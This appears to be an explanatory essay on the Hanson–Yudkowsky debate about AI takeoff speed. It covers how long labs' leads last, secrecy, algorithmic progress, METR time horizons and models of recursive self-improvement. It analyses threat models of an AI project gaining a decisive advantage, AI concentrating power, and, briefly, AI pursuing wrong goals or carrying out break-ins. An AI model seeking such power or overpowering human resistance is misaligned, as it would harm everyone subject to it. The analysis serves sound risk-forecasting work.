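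In July 2025, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental models that had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. A comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the post setting out the bet's terms, called this close to a win for Yudkowsky, although it might not have met the exact conditions. He had been less surprised than his opponent by the speed of progress. But two companies reached the same score, so the result did not support the idea that one company was ahead. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

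### Hanson since ChatGPT

Language models have not changed Hanson's mind. In *AI risk again* (March 2023), he wrote that the world economy would probably go through a roughly ten-year transition sometime in the next few centuries. After that it might double every few months, instead of every fifteen years as it does now, most likely because of AI. He rejected the idea that one small venture could cause this alone.

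For that to happen, he argued, the venture would need a single extremely powerful innovation and would have to keep others from using it while its system grew. The system would also have to outperform the rest of the world in most important areas, manage enormous internal coordination and pursue its own plans. He thought chatbots were especially unlike such a system. He later added that even a language model with human-level performance could not try to "foom" unless it was very good at designing and testing new AI architectures.

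Some of these conditions look easier to meet than they did in 2023. The Claude model that found the core of a new 3-SAT algorithm without human input was doing work much closer to AI design than anything the first ChatGPT could do. The conditions about size and secrecy have changed less, and they are the ones the five cases test.

Hanson has also argued that very large advances, advances that improve many abilities and advances that stay secret for a long time are each rare, so an advance with all three features must be much rarer. If the three features are independent and each has a 10 percent chance, the combination has a 0.1 percent chance. But they may not be independent, because a company has the strongest reason to hide an advance that is both large and broad. If secrecy is 50 percent likely for such advances, the chance rises to 0.5 percent, which is still small.

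*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* criticises Hanson's reliance on past growth. It argues that science predicts the future by finding mechanisms, and that the pace of earlier transitions is, by itself, weak evidence about the next one. The same criticism applies to the record since 2012, because short leads in the past are a good guide only if the reasons for them persist. Rivals caught up because they learned that an advance was possible, hired people who understood it, had access to the product and could afford similar compute.

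### Famous cases and shrinking publication

Choosing famous cases hides how common large advances are and may make leads look shorter than they usually are. The transformer is famous partly because it was so widely copied. If a company had kept an equally good design secret, historians of AI might not know about it.

However, a company with a powerful secret should release models that stay ahead for reasons rivals can't work out. On Epoch AI's index, no model released between March 2025 and April 2026 stayed ahead of all rivals for much longer than seven months. Mertens and colleagues, who did not choose models for their fame, also found no consistently efficient company in their regression on 809 models. Both checks could miss a secret only if its owner used it internally without selling the results.

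Voluntary publication helped followers in the early cases, and companies now publish much less. If publication had been the main reason for short leads, they should have become longer:

| Advance | What the originator disclosed | Lead over the strongest rival |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Method and GPU code | At most 13 months |
| Transformer, 2017 | Method and code | Under 7 months, in translation |
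| GPT-3, 2020 | Method, but not the training code or parameters | About 7 months |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Results, but not the size, data or compute | 9 to 12 months |
| o1, 2024 | Results and the general idea | 4 months in mathematics and programming, 6.5 more broadly |

The length of leads shows no clear trend. Secrecy may still have helped leaders, because rivals became richer and more numerous over these years, which by itself would have shortened leads. OpenAI might have lost its lead in reasoning sooner if it had published o1's method. Less publication has probably hurt small groups most. Many of them learned how to train reasoning models from DeepSeek's paper, and they would have to wait longer for such methods if companies like DeepSeek stopped publishing too.

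Every originator in the table announced its advance, which showed rivals that it was worth pursuing. If a laboratory kept a new system entirely secret, rivals would not get that signal, but they could still make the discovery independently, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

### Spread among a few rich companies

Only a few American and Chinese companies have trained models near the frontier, whereas Hanson originally expected improvements to spread through an economy of many firms selling to one another. Groups without large computing clusters waited about two years for a model like GPT-3. No single project has dominated so far, but access to the technology is far from equal.

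The ability to use AI has spread much further than the ability to build it. Anyone with suitable computers can run the best open-weight models, which trail the frontier by roughly three to ten months. But users depend on a few companies to keep releasing these models, and most could not train a successor themselves.

Christiano later remarked that the dispute had shifted since 2008 from whether nine people in a basement could take over the world to whether a $10 trillion company could grow explosively to $300 trillion. The economist Roger Myerson (2026) warns in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that, even without a single winner, AI could concentrate global power enough to undermine political institutions. Whether a transition shared by several companies would be safe is a separate question, and Christiano thought the danger of AI pursuing the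 wrong goals had little to do with takeoff speed.

### A new method that needs little compute

Frontier training is expensive and visible, so a small group would find it hard to get ahead unnoticed. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks this may change. He expects a different kind of AI to replace large language models, and he argued in his 2025 essay "Brain in a box in a basement" that it could improve suddenly.

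His later post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), uses the history of language models to support that view. He accepts that the transformer was a major advance and that the Chinchilla correction mattered. He estimates that, apart from those two, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes a factor of two or three to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5 to several other well-known changes combined, and perhaps two to everything else.

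This is much slower than the usual estimates. Amodei's guess of fourfold a year would come to thousands of times over seven years, and Byrnes suspects that it counts some hardware improvements twice. He checked his own figures against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests this breakdown:

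| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Code better suited to the hardware | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| Total | 600 |

The breakdown shows only that his account is plausible, since he chose the factors to fit the total. He also writes that he has never trained a language model and is not an expert on the subject.

If Byrnes is right, researchers get close to the best possible version of a method soon after they find it, so a new method would need few of the small refinements that Hanson's argument relies on. Byrnes expects the next kind of AI to need very little compute and no large body of training data, so its inventors could test changes quickly. They also would not need to raise billions of dollars or order chips that rivals could count. Two large changes dominate the Gundlach decomposition, which is therefore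 awkward for Hanson's view, even though both changes spread.

Low cost would help followers too, as it did with AlexNet and reasoning training. If a method needs little money and no special data, only secrecy protects its owner's lead. The danger is that improvement might take weeks while a leak or independent discovery takes months. Nothing in the record shows how likely such a method is, and Byrnes himself does not consider the analogy with language models strong evidence.

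### What a four-month lead is worth

A lead of a few months means more when progress is faster. METR measures the pace by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months. By November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

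The leader's time horizon is longer than the follower's by a factor of 2^(L/T), where L is the lead and T the doubling time, both in months:

| Lead | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 13 months | 3.6 | 12 |

The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. A rival four months behind such a model would have a time horizon of about 12.5 hours. If each model has a constant chance of failing in every hour of work, the leader would complete an 8-hour task 81 percent of the time and the rival 64 percent. On a 27-hour task, the figures would be 50 and 22 percent.

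The follower can make up for some of this by paying for more attempts. If it attempts the 27-hour task three times, it has a 53 percent chance of at least one success, slightly better than the leader's chance with one attempt. This works when someone can recognise the correct answer, as with a computer program that must pass tests. It works less well for a business strategy or a secret operation that allows only one attempt.

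A company's power depends not only on its model's time horizon but also on how many copies it can run, what resources it controls and how others respond. A time horizon 2.2 times as long therefore does not make a company 2.2 times as powerful. A rival with a slightly weaker model but more chips could do more work in total. A decisive advantage, meaning the ability to overpower everyone else or ignore their resistance, would require much more than finishing longer tasks.

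Small differences can still matter if an important ability has a threshold. In July 2026, Kimi K3 was only about five months behind the frontier overall, but it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the strongest models managed about half the time. Yudkowsky described this kind of gap to Christiano. It gives the leader a temporary monopoly on one ability, and whether that is decisive depends on what the leader can do with the ability before others acquire it.

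### How a lead could grow by itself

In all five cases, people did most of the research, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario concerns an AI that improves the next AI, so a leader's advantage could compound. Christiano replied that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it, and that progress will speed up gradually. Yudkowsky objected that feedback does not have to act gradually. In a nuclear reactor, 10,000 generations of neutrons leave about one neutron in 22,000 if each generation is 0.999 times as large as the last, but produce about 22,000 for every one at the start if each is 1.001 times as large.

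The summary of their dispute questions this comparison, because ideas do not decay as neutrons do, and an AI that keeps finding improvements will keep getting better even if it does so slowly. What matters is whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. A simple model is

growth rate = c × A^(a − b)

Here A is the AI's capability and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much faster a better AI does research, and b measures how much harder further improvements become. If a equals b, capability grows exponentially. If b is larger, growth slows down, and if a is larger, it accelerates.

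Acceleration alone does not lengthen a lead in time. If two companies have the same resources and follow the same curve, the follower reaches every level a fixed number of months after the leader. But the gap in capability grows. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one takes 20 percent less time than the one before, and the follower always stays four months behind:

| Months since the start | Leader's capability divided by the follower's |
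|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 30 |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They imply that the doublings would become infinitely fast after 18 months, so something would have to slow them down before then. But if the acceleration lasted long enough, the same four-month lead that gave a factor of two at the start could give a very large one.

A shortage of anything the AI cannot speed up would weaken the effect. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, Jones (2026) compares the economy to a chain whose weakest links limit its strength. Even if machines do most tasks very quickly, the remaining human tasks limit total output. The same reasoning applies to AI research. If AI does 80 percent of the work ten times as fast, the whole job takes 0.28 of the original time (0.2 + 0.8/10), which makes it about 3.6 times as fast. Even with infinitely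 fast AI, it would be only five times as fast. The remaining 20 percent might be large experiments that have to wait for chips. Jones expects such limits to delay AI's effects without preventing them.

For the lead, measured in months, to grow, the leader would also need something its followers lack. This could be a better AI that only its own researchers can use. If it sells that AI, rivals can distil it or use it to speed up their own work. Companies already have such an advantage for short periods, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. The leader's profits could also buy so much compute that rivals can't keep up.

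METR's results show that progress has accelerated, but not that a self-sustaining loop has begun, because companies have also spent far more on compute and staff. Time horizons rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours, passing through many intermediate lengths, which fits Christiano's prediction of a gradual approach better than a sudden jump from useless to superhuman research. Yudkowsky could still be right about a threshold that AI has not reached.

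The length of the takeoff matters as much as its shape. *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (Cole, 2026) reports a warning from Anton Korinek, an economist now at Anthropic, that fully automated AI research could set off an explosion in economic growth within three years. Followers four to thirteen months behind would take part in most of a three-year takeoff but would miss one that lasted a few weeks, which the originator could finish alone with only an ordinary lead.
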